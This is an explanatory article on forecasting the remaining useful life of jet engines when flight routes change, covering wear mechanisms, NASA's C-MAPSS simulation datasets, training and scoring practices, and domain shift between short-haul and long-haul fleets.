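# Predicting the remaining useful life of aircraft engines when flight conditions change

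## How jet engines wear and why their remaining life is predicted

The remaining useful life (RUL) of a jet engine is the number of flights or flight hours left before it reaches a defined end of life. Engines wear a little on every flight, and each one eventually has to come off the aircraft for a shop visit, which requires money, a spare engine and a workshop slot. Shafi (2015), in *Civil Aero-Propulsion Application*, put engine work at about a third of all aircraft maintenance costs. An airline that knows months ahead which engine will need a shop visit can plan for it.

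Prognostics is the branch of engineering that predicts when a component will no longer do its job, whereas fault detection finds a defect that is already there. Many recent predictions come from neural networks trained on sensor data from engines with known lifetimes. These networks often make errors when engines start flying a different kind of route. The reasons begin with which engine parts wear out and how much of that wear sensors can detect.

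### The path of the air, and what wears along it

In a turbofan, the usual engine of a modern airliner, a large fan at the front pulls in air. Most of the air flows through a duct around the engine's core and provides most of the thrust. The rest enters the core, where a low-pressure compressor and then a high-pressure compressor squeeze it. In the combustor, fuel burns in the compressed air, and the hot gas then expands through a high-pressure turbine and a low-pressure turbine before leaving at the back. The high-pressure turbine turns the high-pressure compressor through one shaft, and the low-pressure turbine turns the fan and the low-pressure compressor through another.

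*A Forward Model for Route- and Season-Dependent High-Pressure Compressor Efficiency Deterioration* (Zhan, Arana-Catania and colleagues, 2026) models an engine much like the CFM56-7B of the Boeing 737. Its fan and twelve compressor stages raise the pressure of the core air about 33-fold, and 5.3 kilograms of air go around the core for every kilogram that goes through it.

The blade tips run very close to the casing. When flight loads bend the engine, or when the rotor and casing heat up at different rates, the tips rub and the gap widens. Air or gas then leaks over the tips without doing any work. In the 1970s NASA had the makers of two wide-body engines, the JT9D and the CF6, find out where those engines lost performance. Mehalic and Ziemianski (1980), in *Performance Deterioration of Commercial High-Bypass Ratio Turbofan Engines*, expressed the loss as extra fuel burnt per unit of thrust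 in cruise. The average JT9D needed 0.7 percent more fuel after its first few flights, 2.0 percent more after 1,000 flights and 3.0 percent more after 3,000. Wider gaps accounted for all of the initial loss. At 1,000 flights they accounted for about half, and the rest came from heat-warped turbine parts and roughened blades in the fan and low-pressure compressor. The percentages come from old engines and should not be applied to current ones. The mechanisms are less dated, since Shafi listed very similar ones 35 years later.

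Fouling is the build-up of dirt. Particles smaller than about 10 micrometres stick to the compressor blades, roughen them and narrow the passages between them, so the compressor passes less air and becomes less efficient. (Efficiency is the work a loss-free compressor would need for the same pressure rise, divided by the work the real one takes.) In the simulation by Zhan and colleagues, the damage builds quickly and then levels off. At the dust levels of Marrakech, the high-pressure compressor reached half of its eventual loss after 264 flights and nine-tenths after 862. In two sets of service data from the JT9D, the nine-tenths point came at 769 and 1,085 flights, which makes the simulated timing plausible, although the JT9D is a different engine. The eventual loss is small, about a third of a percentage point of efficiency. The pace depended strongly on place and season, which matters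 more here than the size of the loss. A return flight at Marrakech in summer brought more than five times as much dust into the compressor as one in winter, so two engines with the same number of flights can have different amounts of wear.

Erosion occurs when hard particles wear down the edges of the blades and change their shape. Washing removes much of the dirt left by fouling, but it cannot replace eroded metal. *Gas Turbine Degradation* (Kurz, Meher-Homji and Brun, 2014), a tutorial on industrial turbines, therefore sorts losses by what it takes to reverse them. Operators can reverse some losses while the turbine stays in service, others require an overhaul, and some remain even after an overhaul.

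Heat does its worst damage in the high-pressure turbine, just behind the combustor, where the gas can be hotter than 1,500 °C. The constant pull of rotation slowly stretches the turbine blades (creep), repeated starts and take-offs crack them (fatigue), and their surface oxidises and flakes.

Most of these mechanisms make the compressor or turbine less efficient, so the engine must burn more fuel to give the same thrust, and the exhaust gas gets hotter. Airlines therefore monitor the exhaust gas temperature (EGT), and in particular the EGT margin, which Sassofia (2024) defines as the difference between the peak temperature during take-off and the certified limit. When little or no margin remains, the airline has to remove the engine from the aircraft.

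### What a sensor reading contains

Sensors on the engine record temperatures and pressures along the gas path, shaft speeds and fuel flow, but none of them measures wear. The most informative temperature, at the turbine entry, is too high to measure in service, so the cooler exhaust temperature further back is used instead.

Each reading mixes the state of the engine with the conditions of the moment. In symbols, a reading is

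$$x = g(w, c) + \varepsilon,$$

where $w$ is the wear, $c$ stands for the conditions (altitude, speed, air temperature, thrust) and $\varepsilon$ is noise. A forecaster wants $w$ and gets $x$. Hot air on the runway raises the exhaust temperature at take-off. Pilots of a lightly loaded aircraft often take off at 10 to 15 percent less than full thrust, and that lowers it. A healthy engine at full thrust on a hot afternoon can thus show the same exhaust temperature as a worn engine at reduced thrust on a cold morning.

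The usual remedy is to correct the readings to standard conditions. The patent *Apparatus for monitoring gas turbine engine operation* describes this for shaft speeds, exhaust temperature and fuel flow. But correction has limits. *Towards Real-World RUL Prediction for Aircraft Compressors Under Variable Conditions* (2026) selected surge margin as the signal that tracked wear most consistently across a real fleet of aircraft compressors. Surge margin is the distance between a compressor's operating point and the point where its airflow breaks down. It also varied strongly with flight phase and throttle setting.

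Some wear may not appear in the data at all, in which case no correction can reveal it. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026) uses only readings from steady cruise and acknowledges that such a method would miss a loss that shows only at take-off power.

### When an engine leaves the wing

Some parts have a fixed life. If a spinning disk bursts, its fragments carry more energy than the surrounding structure can absorb. Manufacturers and authorities therefore set a maximum number of flights for disks, shafts and similar parts. Airlines must replace these parts at that limit, even if they look new or a forecast predicts they would last longer.

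Mechanics also inspect the inside of the engine on a schedule, using a thin camera called a borescope to look for cracks and missing metal. If the damage exceeds the limits in the manual, the engine goes to the shop. These inspections find damage that exhaust temperature may not reveal, such as a crack that has not yet changed the flow of gas.

Under condition-based removal, the airline takes an engine off when measurements show that it needs to be removed, for example because the EGT margin is nearly gone. Prediction adds an estimate of how many flights the engine has left. If the margin has fallen to ten degrees, the airline can use that estimate to judge whether the engine will last through the summer.

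Mehalic and Ziemianski reported in 1980 that airlines already repaired the JT9D and the CF6 on condition rather than at fixed intervals. Engineers today follow the trend in each engine's data and plan removals from it, so a learned forecast has to do better than a trend line and an experienced engineer, not just better than a fixed schedule. *Predictive Maintenance* (2026), a study of learned RUL prediction for combat aircraft, makes the alternative look cruder than it is by describing overhaul at fixed hours or cycles as typical airline practice.

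Forecasts that are too early cause different problems from those that are too late. If the forecast is too early, the airline pays for a shop visit sooner than necessary, spreads the cost over fewer flight hours and may discard parts with life left in them. If it is too late, the engine reaches its limit before a spare or a workshop slot is ready, and the aircraft may stand idle. Waiting can also make the repair more expensive. In Shafi's account, the maintenance cost per flight hour falls as engines stay on the wing longer, until deterioration accelerates and the cost rises steeply. The worst outcome is a failure in flight, which inspections and fixed limits on part life are meant to prevent even when a forecast is wrong.

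### An airline changes its routes

Suppose an airline has flown one type of engine for years on routes of about an hour and a half. This length is realistic, since the trade journal Aircraft Commerce gives 2,800 to 3,000 flight hours and 1,900 to 2,000 flights a year as typical for the LEAP-1A, an engine of the Airbus A320neo. The airline counts engine life in cycles, each being one flight from take-off to landing. It has kept every engine's sensor data up to the end of its life, which it defines as the flight on which the EGT margin runs out. It can therefore calculate the true RUL at any point in these records by subtraction. For example, an engine whose margin ran out on flight 9,000 had an RUL of 3,000 cycles after flight 6,000. The airline uses these records to train a model that works.

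Now the airline puts the same type of engine on six-hour routes. This changes the flight profile, which is how altitude, speed and thrust vary over a flight and how long each phase lasts. Flying 3,000 hours a year used to take about 2,000 flights and now takes 500.

No single rate converts engine life on short routes into life on long ones, because each kind of damage builds up differently. Fatigue from starts and take-offs grows roughly with the number of flights. Creep grows with hours at high temperature, most of which are spent in cruise. Fouling depends on dust near the ground. Zhan and colleagues counted only the dust taken in during taxiing and flight below 6,000 metres, and by that count a six-hour flight takes in about as much as a short one between the same airports.

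The reason for removing an engine can also change with route length and thrust rating. Aircraft Commerce reported that on the CFM56-5A and -5B, which power the Airbus A320 family, loss of EGT margin is more significant in short-haul use, while mechanical deterioration of the hardware appears after long running hours. Shafi described a similar split across the industry. In the V2500-A5 family, five variants share the same turbomachinery but differ in the thrust that their control units allow. Aircraft Commerce noted that airlines usually do not remove the lower-rated variants for lost EGT margin, but that lost margin does play a part in removals of the higher-rated ones on the larger A321. If the airline in the example defines the end of life by EGT margin alone, its model may be forecasting an event that no longer determines when its engines are removed.

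Researchers have a vocabulary for this situation. A sub-fleet is a group of engines of one type that an airline operates in a similar way, so the airline now has a short-route sub-fleet and a long-route one. The short-route engines, whose lifetimes it knows, are the source. The long-route engines, to which it wants to apply the model, are the target. Nejjar, Geissmann and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Adaptation via Alignment of Operation Profile for Remaining Useful Lifetime Prediction*, write the two sets of data as

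$$D_s = \{(x_s^i, y_s^i)\}_{i=1}^{n_s}, \qquad D_t = \{x_t^i\}_{i=1}^{n_t}.$$

Each $x$ is a stretch of readings from several sensors, and each $y$, called the label, is the corresponding RUL. The target set has no labels because none of the long-route engines has reached the end of its life yet.

Domain shift is a difference between source and target, and it can take two forms. The readings themselves may follow another distribution, $P_s(x) \neq P_t(x)$. This is certain to happen in the example, since a six-hour flight consists mostly of cruise. Or the relation between readings and remaining life may differ, $P_s(y \mid x) \neq P_t(y \mid x)$. Two engines may show identical readings in cruise, yet one has 3,000 flights left because its flights are short and the other has 1,200 because each of its flights does more damage. (The figures are invented.)

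Domain adaptation adjusts the model to the target using target data with few or no RUL labels. Researchers call it unsupervised when there are no labels. The method appeals to the airline because the long-route engines produce readings from their first day, while labels will take years to arrive.

### Why complete histories are scarce

The airline in the example has an unusually large stock of run-to-failure records, meaning sensor data that covers a component's life up to its defined end. Maintenance is meant to prevent literal failure. *Deep Domain Adaptation for Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (Wang, Ragab and colleagues, 2025) gives safety and cost as the reasons turbofans rarely run until they fail.

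Defining the end of life as a removal limit, such as zero EGT margin, solves only part of the problem because many engines come off the wing before they reach that limit. If an engine comes off at flight 7,000 because a disk has used up its permitted life, statisticians call its record censored because it shows only that the margin lasted at least 7,000 flights.

Repairs complicate the records further. An overhaul that concentrates on the combustor and the high-pressure turbine recovers about 75 percent of a new engine's EGT margin, a Lufthansa Technik manager said in Aviation Week's *Engine MROs Seek Improved EGT Margins*, so the engine returns to service partly worn. Its parts may also change. Mehalic and Ziemianski described workshops that split engines into modules, repaired and stocked the modules, and then assembled a "new" engine from those in stock. The records under one serial number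 can therefore cover parts with different histories.

Researchers seldom get access to the little complete data that exists. *Towards Real-World RUL Prediction for Aircraft Compressors Under Variable Conditions* attributes this to fleet data being proprietary and components having long lives. Long lives also make forecasts slow to check. *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (2023) points out that a predicted RUL can't be compared with the actual one until the end of life. At 2,000 flights a year, a forecast of 4,000 remaining flights takes two years to confirm. If the airline acts on the forecast and removes the engine early, the forecast can't be confirmed because the engine never reaches the end of its life.

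Much of the research therefore relies on simulated engines, which a computer program can run to failure any number of times. But when every engine in a fleet flies until it fails, age alone is a strong predictor of RUL. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* withholds age from its model because the model could otherwise score well without detecting any wear. Age is not a reliable predictor for real engines, because airlines repair them and remove them early.

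## Simulated engine data and how models are trained and scored

Most simulated engines in RUL research come from a NASA program, the Commercial Modular Aero-Propulsion System Simulation (C-MAPSS), which models a large turbofan of about 90,000 pounds of thrust. A researcher enters the flight conditions and the state of each component, and the program calculates the temperatures, pressures and shaft speeds along the gas path.

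The researcher simulates wear by lowering a component's efficiency, or its flow (the amount of air it passes), a little on each flight until the engine crosses a limit. In the equation $x = g(w, c) + \varepsilon$, the researcher chooses the wear $w$ and the conditions $c$, and the program computes $g(w, c)$. Because each simulation runs until the engine reaches the limit, the RUL is known exactly for every flight, but the wear is only as realistic as the rule used to generate it.

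NASA distributes two collections of engine lives made this way. C-MAPSS, from 2008, has the same name as the program, and N-CMAPSS, from 2021, adds an N for "new".

### C-MAPSS: one set of readings per flight

Saxena, Goebel and colleagues (2008), in *Damage Propagation Modeling for Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Simulation*, gave each simulated engine a random amount of initial wear, then made its flow and efficiency fall exponentially at a rate that varied randomly between engines. This loss represents an unspecified fault that keeps getting worse, rather than a particular mechanism such as fouling or creep.

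Each flight contributes one set of readings. Saxena (2010) reasoned in *Simulating Degradation Data for Prognostic Algorithm Development* that ordinary wear is unlikely to jump during a flight, so one set can describe the engine's health. The simulation then calculates how far the engine is from several limits, including the exhaust temperature limit and the points where airflow breaks down. The smallest of these margins is the health index, and the engine's life ends when this index reaches zero.

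Each row of the data has 26 numbers: the engine number, the flight number, three operating settings (altitude, speed and throttle) and 21 sensor readings. The data has four subsets. The engine counts and lifetimes below come from *A Deep Learning-Based Stacking Ensemble Framework for Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life* (2026).

| Subset | Operating conditions | Fault modes | Training engines | Test engines | Shortest and longest training life (flights) |
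|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FD001 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 128 to 362 |
| FD002 | 6 | 1 | 260 | 259 | 128 to 378 |
| FD003 | 1 | 2 | 100 | 100 | 145 to 525 |
| FD004 | 6 | 2 | 249 | 248 | 128 to 543 |

The training engines run to failure. Each test engine's record stops before failure, in one case after only 19 flights, and the task is to predict how many flights remained.

In FD002 and FD004, every engine switches among six combinations of altitude, speed and throttle from one flight to the next. The sensor readings jump when the conditions change, which hides the slow drift from wear. But all the engines in a subset fly under the same six combinations, so none are specifically short-haul or long-haul. A model can therefore do well on FD004 without being tested on engines that fly differently from the ones it was trained on.

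### N-CMAPSS: whole flights

For *Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Dataset under Real Flight Conditions for Prognostics and Diagnostics* (2021), Arias Chao, Kulkarni and colleagues fed the same program with conditions recorded on board a commercial jet. The data have one reading per second, made up of 14 sensor values and four condition variables: altitude, speed, throttle and the air temperature at the fan inlet. The files also contain quantities that no airline could measure, such as the true efficiency of each component, and a fair test has to withhold these from the model.

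The dataset contains 128 engines in eight subsets, DS01 to DS08, with seven failure modes. Faults can affect any of the five rotating components (the fan, both compressors and both turbines), whereas in the older data they affected only two.

The flights fall into three classes by length, which are short (1 to 3 hours), medium (3 to 5 hours) and long (more than 5 hours). Each engine stays in one class for its whole life, so the classes can serve as sub-fleets. The recordings came from a single aircraft and cover 18 short flights, 149 medium and 185 long. A short-class engine that lasts 76 flights must therefore repeat some of the recorded flights.

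Wear proceeds in stages. An engine starts with a small random loss in each component, and normal use then adds a constant amount per flight. At some point a fault begins, and the loss grows faster, roughly as

$$e^{a t^{b}} - 1,$$

where $t$ counts flights, $a$ lies between 0.001 and 0.003, and $b$ lies between 1.4 and 1.6. Both are random, so no two engines decline in quite the same way.

The moment when the fault begins depends on how the engine has flown. Each component can tolerate a certain amount of energy, again partly random. The simulation adds up the power $P$ that the component has consumed or produced,

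$$E(t) = \int_0^t P(\tau)\, d\tau,$$

and the fault begins when $E$ exceeds the tolerance. Longer flights use up the tolerance in fewer flights. Arias Chao, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020), in *Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Dataset Under Real Flight Conditions*, give the details for DS02, whose three test engines each fly in a different class:

| Test engine | Flight class | Recorded hours over whole life | Flight on which fault begins | Last flight | Flights from fault to end |
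|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | short | 44 | 36 | 76 | 40 |
| 15 | medium | 119 | 24 | 67 | 43 |
| 11 | long | 183 | 19 | 59 | 40 |

After the fault began, all three engines lasted another 40 to 43 flights, although engine 11's average flight had more than five times as many recorded hours as engine 14's. Three engines are a small sample, but the result is consistent with the formulas, which count wear in flights. In those formulas, the length of a flight only affects when the fault begins.

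In real engines, unlike the simulated ones in N-CMAPSS, creep should make a long flight more damaging than a short one throughout the engine's life. Moving a model between the flight classes of N-CMAPSS is therefore an easier problem than the one an airline faces when it puts its engines on six-hour routes.

### What the simulations leave out

The N-CMAPSS recordings cover only the part of each flight above 10,000 feet. They leave out take-off, when the turbine is hottest and airlines measure EGT margin, and flight through the dusty air near the ground.

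The simulated engines also last about 100 flights at most, while Arias Chao and colleagues acknowledge that real engines last thousands. The simulation includes only faults that change flow or efficiency, so the data can't include a crack that has not yet disturbed the airflow or a disk that reaches its permitted life. It also has no vibration sensors or oil debris monitors, which might detect other kinds of damage.

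The simulation barely models maintenance, representing it only through random noise that lets a component's health improve slightly between flights. Unlike records from real fleets, the simulated data include no censored or patched-together histories.

The sensor noise level is also a guess, though a reasonable one. The researchers had no real data on it, so they added random noise 65 decibels below the signal, or about one part in 1,800 of the reading. They report that this agrees with published measurement uncertainties for modern engines. A sensor that slowly drifts out of calibration would be a different problem, because drift can look like engine wear.

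### From readings to a forecast

The first step is to choose sensors, because some of the 21 in C-MAPSS hardly change during an engine's life and carry no information about wear. *General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction* (Yan, Sarabi and colleagues, 2026) kept 15, and many others keep 14. An older survey, *Review and Analysis of Algorithmic Approaches Developed for Prognostics on CMAPSS Dataset* (Ramasso and Saxena, 2014), found that the most common choice was a set of seven.

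Next comes scaling. Temperatures run to hundreds of degrees while some pressure ratios are close to one, and a network trains badly on inputs of such different sizes. A common remedy is to replace each reading $x$ by

$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of that sensor. Both must come from the training engines alone, because otherwise information about the test engines leaks into the model. For FD002 and FD004, many researchers calculate a separate $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for each of the six conditions, which removes much of the jumping from flight to flight.

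Researchers cut each engine's record into overlapping windows because a single flight shows little about a trend. With a window of 30, the first example contains flights 1 to 30, the second contains flights 2 to 31, and so on, so an engine that flew 200 times yields 171 examples. In the stacking-ensemble study, the 100 training engines of FD001 yield 17,731 examples, but these still come from only 100 independent engine lives.

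Each window then needs a label, which is the RUL at its last flight. Here most C-MAPSS studies make a change. A healthy engine with 300 flights left gives much the same readings as one with 200 left, so asking a network to tell them apart mostly teaches it noise. Researchers therefore cap the label, usually at 125 flights:

$$y = \min(\text{RUL}, 125).$$

With this cap, the correct answer is 125 for most of a long-lived engine's life, and the countdown starts only near the end. The practice goes back to the 2008 competition for which NASA first released such data, where one of the winning entries used a cap of 130. A forecast of 125 means "125 or more", which does not help an airline that wants to book a workshop slot a year ahead.

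The researcher then fits a network, usually one of three types or a mixture of them. A convolutional network slides small filters along the window. Each filter multiplies the readings of a few neighbouring flights by learned weights and adds up the results, so it responds to local patterns such as a temperature that rises while a pressure falls. A recurrent network processes the window one flight at a time and carries a set of numbers from each flight to the next. In its most common form, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), learned "gates" set how much of the old numbers to keep and how much of the new reading to add. These networks can be small. *ProgNet* (Berghout, Mouss and colleagues, 2022) used two LSTM layers of twenty units each.

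An attention network, the type behind today's language models, compares every step in the window with every other step. It uses these comparisons to calculate weights, which add up to one and determine how much each step contributes to the output. An early flight can affect the forecast as directly as the latest one. *Asymmetric-Loss-Guided Hybrid CNN-BiLSTM-Attention Model for Industrial RUL Prediction with Interpretable Failure Heatmaps* (2026) combines all three types, as its title suggests.

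Each network is trained the same way. It starts with random weights and predicts the RUL for a batch of windows. An optimiser then calculates how the error would change with each weight and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. Yan and colleagues repeated this for 60 passes through the training data.

Finally, the researcher needs to test the model on engines that played no part in training. Two consecutive windows of 30 flights have 29 flights in common, so if someone shuffles all the windows and sets a fifth of them aside for testing, nearly every test window will have a near-copy in the training set. The network can then score well by memorising engines. *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning* (2026) measured this effect on data from bearings and found that changing only how the data was split moved the reported accuracy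 by more than 70 percentage points. The size of the effect may differ for engines, but the mechanism is the same for any overlapping windows.

The remedy is to split the data by engine, so that all the windows from one engine fall on the same side of the split. *Calibrating Prediction Timeliness Through Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization for Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (2026), for example, uses 85 of the 100 training engines in FD001 to fit the model and the other 15 to choose settings, such as the size of the network. The 100 official test engines should be used only once, at the end.

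### Two ways to measure the error

Let $y_i$ be the true RUL of engine $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ the prediction, and $d_i = \hat{y}_i - y_i$ the error. A positive error means that the engine fails earlier than predicted, so the warning comes too late. The root mean square error is

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i^2}.$$

It is in flights, which makes it easy to interpret, but it treats early and late errors alike. For an airline they are not alike, since a late forecast can leave an aircraft without an engine. The organisers of the 2008 competition therefore used a lopsided measure, now known as the NASA score. *FedCMAPSS* (2026) states it as

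$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i, \qquad s_i = \begin{cases} e^{-d_i/13} - 1 & \text{if } d_i < 0 \text{ (early)} \\ e^{d_i/10} - 1 & \text{if } d_i \ge 0 \text{ (late).} \end{cases}$$

A perfect forecast scores 0, and lower scores are better. A forecast that is 10 flights late scores $e^{1} - 1 \approx 1.72$, and one that is 10 flights early scores $e^{10/13} - 1 \approx 1.16$. A forecast that is 40 flights late scores $e^{4} - 1 \approx 53.6$, about as much as 31 forecasts that are each 10 flights late. Under squared error, it would count only as much as 16 of them.

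A few large prediction errors can therefore determine the score for a whole fleet. This makes some sense in maintenance, where one stranded aircraft may cost more than many slightly premature shop visits. But it also makes the score unstable, because a model's rank can depend on two or three unusual engines. Airline economics also don't determine the constants 10 and 13. A real operator's costs would be different and would be unlikely to grow exponentially without limit.

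RMSE and the NASA score can rank models differently. In *Operating-Condition Normalization in C-MAPSS*, Adeel (2026) scaled the FD002 readings separately for each flight condition and trained XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The RMSE fell, but the NASA score worsened from 12,616 to 13,289.

The score is also a sum over the test engines, so it grows with the number of engines. The LSTM in *Predictive Maintenance* scored 320 on FD001, which has 100 test engines, and 1,534 on FD004, which has 248. Per engine, its score was about twice as bad on FD004 (6.2 versus 3.2), although the total was almost five times as high.

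### How accurate the models are when engines fly alike

On C-MAPSS, good models have an RMSE of roughly 11 to 15 flights. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines* (2025) lists published results of 11.4 on FD001 and 11.3 on FD003, both from an attention network. It describes 14.8 on FD002 and 14.3 on FD004, the subsets with six conditions, as state of the art. The LSTM in *Predictive Maintenance* has similar errors of 13.3 on FD001 and 15.7 on FD004.

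The errors on N-CMAPSS are smaller. *CruiseBench* (2026) uses only the cruise part of each flight and removes columns that could reveal the remaining life. Its best model had a mean RMSE of 3.5 flights across the subsets, and the second best had 3.9.

These errors need to be compared with a simple baseline, because N-CMAPSS engines have short and similar lifetimes. The six training engines of DS02 lasted 74 flights on average, so someone with no sensor data could predict an engine's RUL by subtracting its age from 74. On the three test engines, which lasted 59, 67 and 76 flights, this gives an RMSE of about 10 flights if each engine counts equally. The *CruiseBench* result covers several subsets, so it isn't directly comparable, but it suggests that the sensors add useful information. An error of a few flights is also less impressive here than it would be for an engine that lasts 9,000 flights.

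Arias Chao and colleagues point out that two of the three test engines in DS02 make shorter and lower flights than the training engines. DS02 therefore also partly tests how models handle different flight conditions.

### Why published scores are hard to compare

In 2014 Ramasso and Saxena examined 40 publications that used the C-MAPSS data and found that only 11 had trained on the full training set and tested on the full test set. They judged many of the published comparisons invalid. Most researchers now use the official test engines, but their studies still differ in other ways.

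The cap on the labels is probably the most important scoring choice. Suppose a test engine has 145 flights left and the model predicts 125. The error is zero if the researcher also caps the true value at 125, and 20 flights if not. If a fifth of the test engines were like this one and the model predicted the rest perfectly, the RMSE would be 0 with the true values capped and 8.9 without. That gap is larger than most differences between competing models.

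Window length can change which engines are in the test set. At least one test engine in FD004 has only 19 recorded flights, too few for a window of 30. Yan and colleagues fill the missing flights with zeros. Dropping such engines instead removes the ones with the least data, which tend to be hard to predict. *Integrating Survival-Based Aging Models with Data-Driven RUL Prognostics* (2026) leaves out the N-CMAPSS subset DS02 because several of its series were too short for the chosen window.

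Studies also differ in which moments of an engine's life they score. The C-MAPSS test requires one prediction per engine, at the flight where its record stops, while N-CMAPSS predictions cover the engine's whole life, according to *Rethinking Remaining Useful Life Prediction with Scarce Time Series Data* (2025). Predictions usually improve as an engine nears the end of its life, so a score that includes many late-life predictions will look better than one that doesn't.

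Even the formula for the NASA score varies. Arias Chao and colleagues print it without the "−1", so a perfect prediction scores 1 instead of 0. This adds 1.2 million to the total over the 1.2 million test readings of DS02. Berghout and colleagues average the score over the readings instead of summing it. They also fine-tuned their network on the entire dataset, so their results are weak evidence of how well it works on new engines.

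Yan and colleagues compared several configurations and reported the one with the lowest error on the test engines. They describe this as usual practice for C-MAPSS and concede that their results "may be optimistic". It would be better to choose the configuration using validation engines held back from training, because a researcher who tries fifty configurations on the same 100 test engines will find one that suits those engines by luck.

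Published scores vary widely. The 2025 collection of results includes a tree-based classifier with an RMSE of 8.0 on FD003 and 11.0 on FD004, well below the figures that the same paper calls the best. Adeel got between 28 and 30 on FD004 with XGBoost, in a careful study that kept engines strictly apart. Both the models and the testing methods must contribute to this spread, but the scores alone don't show how much. A difference of one or two flights between papers therefore means very little. Comparisons within a single study, where every model gets the same labels, windows and engines, are much more informative.

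The 2008 competition shows that a good score on one set of test engines may not carry over to another. Participants could upload predictions for one set every day and get a score. They had only one attempt at the final set, in which the organisers had deliberately changed the distribution of remaining lives. Ramasso and Saxena later published the errors in *Performance Benchmarking and Analysis of Prognostic Methods for CMAPSS Datasets* (2014). The top entry on the first set had an RMSE of 12.4 flights, about as good as recent results on the similar FD002. The top entry on the final set had an RMSE of 23.4, although both sets used the same six flight conditions and the same single fault mode.

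## Theory: why predictions fail when flight conditions change

Good models reach errors of 11 to 15 flights on C-MAPSS, measured on test engines that fly like the training engines. An example with an invented engine, simple enough to work out by hand, shows what can go wrong when test engines fly differently.

### One engine, two routes

Suppose the engine has a single sensor with the reading

$$x = 600 + 2w + 10u,$$

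where $w$ is wear, and $u$ is 0 on short flights and 1 on long ones. The engine fails at $w = 10$, and there is no noise. On short flights wear grows by 0.1 per flight, so a new engine lasts 100 flights.

The airline trains a model on short-route engines only. Since $u$ is always 0 in this data, the model learns

$$\hat{w} = \frac{x - 600}{2}, \qquad \hat{y} = \frac{10 - \hat{w}}{0.1},$$

and makes no errors at all on short routes. On a long flight, however, it treats the extra 10 in the reading as 5 units of wear, which takes 50 flights off the forecast. A long-route engine at $w = 5$ gives a reading of 620, and the model predicts that it has no flights left.

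An engineer can make the wear estimate exact by subtracting $10u$ from every reading. But if long flights wear the engine by 0.2 per flight instead of 0.1, the engine has 25 flights left at $w = 5$. The corrected model predicts 50 because it still divides by the short-route rate.

| Wear | Predicted RUL, uncorrected | Predicted RUL, corrected | True RUL on long flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
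| 2 | 30 | 80 | 40 |
| 5 | 0 | 50 | 25 |
| 8 | 0 | 20 | 10 |

(Negative predictions count as 0.)

The correction turns forecasts that were too early into forecasts that are too late. At $w = 5$, both forecasts are off by 25 flights, but the NASA score rises from 5.8 to 11.2 because it penalises late forecasts more than early ones. For a new engine, the uncorrected forecast is exactly right because the overstated wear and the understated wear rate cancel out.

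That is a coincidence of the numbers, but errors can partly cancel in real data too, and a method that removes only one of them can then make the forecast worse. Researchers use the term negative transfer when adaptation makes predictions on the target worse than those of the unchanged source model.

### Four kinds of shift

The fleets differ in four ways, including shifts in the readings and in how the readings relate to RUL. Correcting one difference may not correct the others.

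The readings are distributed differently, $P_s(x) \neq P_t(x)$. Over a whole life, they run from 600 to 620 on short routes and from 610 to 630 on long ones. Moving a real engine to a hotter airport has a similar effect. *Modeling the Life Cycle Cost of Jet Engine Maintenance* (Seemann, Langhans and colleagues) describes how the exhaust temperature at take-off rises steadily with the outside air temperature up to a "corner point". Above that point, the engine's control system holds the exhaust temperature constant and reduces thrust. Correcting for hot days therefore requires more than subtracting a fixed amount.

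The RUL values also have a different spread:

$$P_s(y) \neq P_t(y).$$

The RUL of a short-route engine falls from 100 to 0 over its life, while that of a long-route engine falls only from 50 to 0. Even if engines on both routes lasted equally long, the spread of RUL would differ between the two fleets while the long-route engines were all young.

The relation between readings and remaining life changes too ($P_s(y \mid x) \neq P_t(y \mid x)$). A reading of 615 means 25 flights left on short routes and 37.5 on long ones. After the correction, a reading of 610 means 50 flights left on short routes and 25 on long ones, so the relation still differs, but in the other direction. *Towards Real-World RUL Prediction for Aircraft Compressors Under Variable Conditions* describes a real case in which compressors mounted at different positions on an aircraft start with different surge margins, so the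 same margin can belong to a nearly new unit or a nearly worn-out one.

Finally, the length of life against which a model measures age can change. If $T$ is total life and $t$ is age, both in flights, the fraction of life left is

$$r = 1 - \frac{t}{T}, \qquad T_s \neq T_t.$$

A model that receives age as an input can learn $T_s = 100$ and count down from it without using the sensor. On long routes, it would then predict 50 more flights for an engine on the day that engine fails.

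*Towards Real-World RUL Prediction for Aircraft Compressors Under Variable Conditions* calls this lifecycle-scale mismatch. Its model encodes age as waves, such as $\sin(2\pi t / T_1)$, with the period $T_1$ fixed from the training fleet. A unit from a fleet with a different lifespan covers a different part of the wave, or the same part at a different stage of wear. Normalising the sensor signal can't correct this error, because it comes from the age input.

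Formally, this is a special case of a change in $P(y \mid x)$, with age as part of $x$. A separate name is useful mainly because it has its own remedy. The compressor study needs no target labels to estimate $T_1$. It fits a straight line to the early decline in a unit's surge margin, extends the line to the level at which training units came off the aircraft, and uses the resulting lifespan as $T_1$.

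Extending early wear in a straight line overestimates an engine's life if wear speeds up with age. If wear grows with the cube of age, for example, it reaches only an eighth of its limit by mid-life, and a line drawn from the start through that point predicts four times the true lifespan. Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Generalization bounds and sample complexity for remaining useful life prediction*, derive a formula for the share of information about the failure time that the early part of a life contains. For the first half of life, their formula gives less than 1 percent under cubic wear and about 11 percent under the nearly linear wear they assume for the C-MAPSS subset FD001.

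### Remaining life depends on flights not yet flown

Let $r(u)$ be the wear from one flight of type $u$, and $u_1, u_2, \dots$ the flights still to come. The RUL of the invented engine is the smallest $n$ for which

$$w + r(u_1) + r(u_2) + \dots + r(u_n) \geq 10.$$

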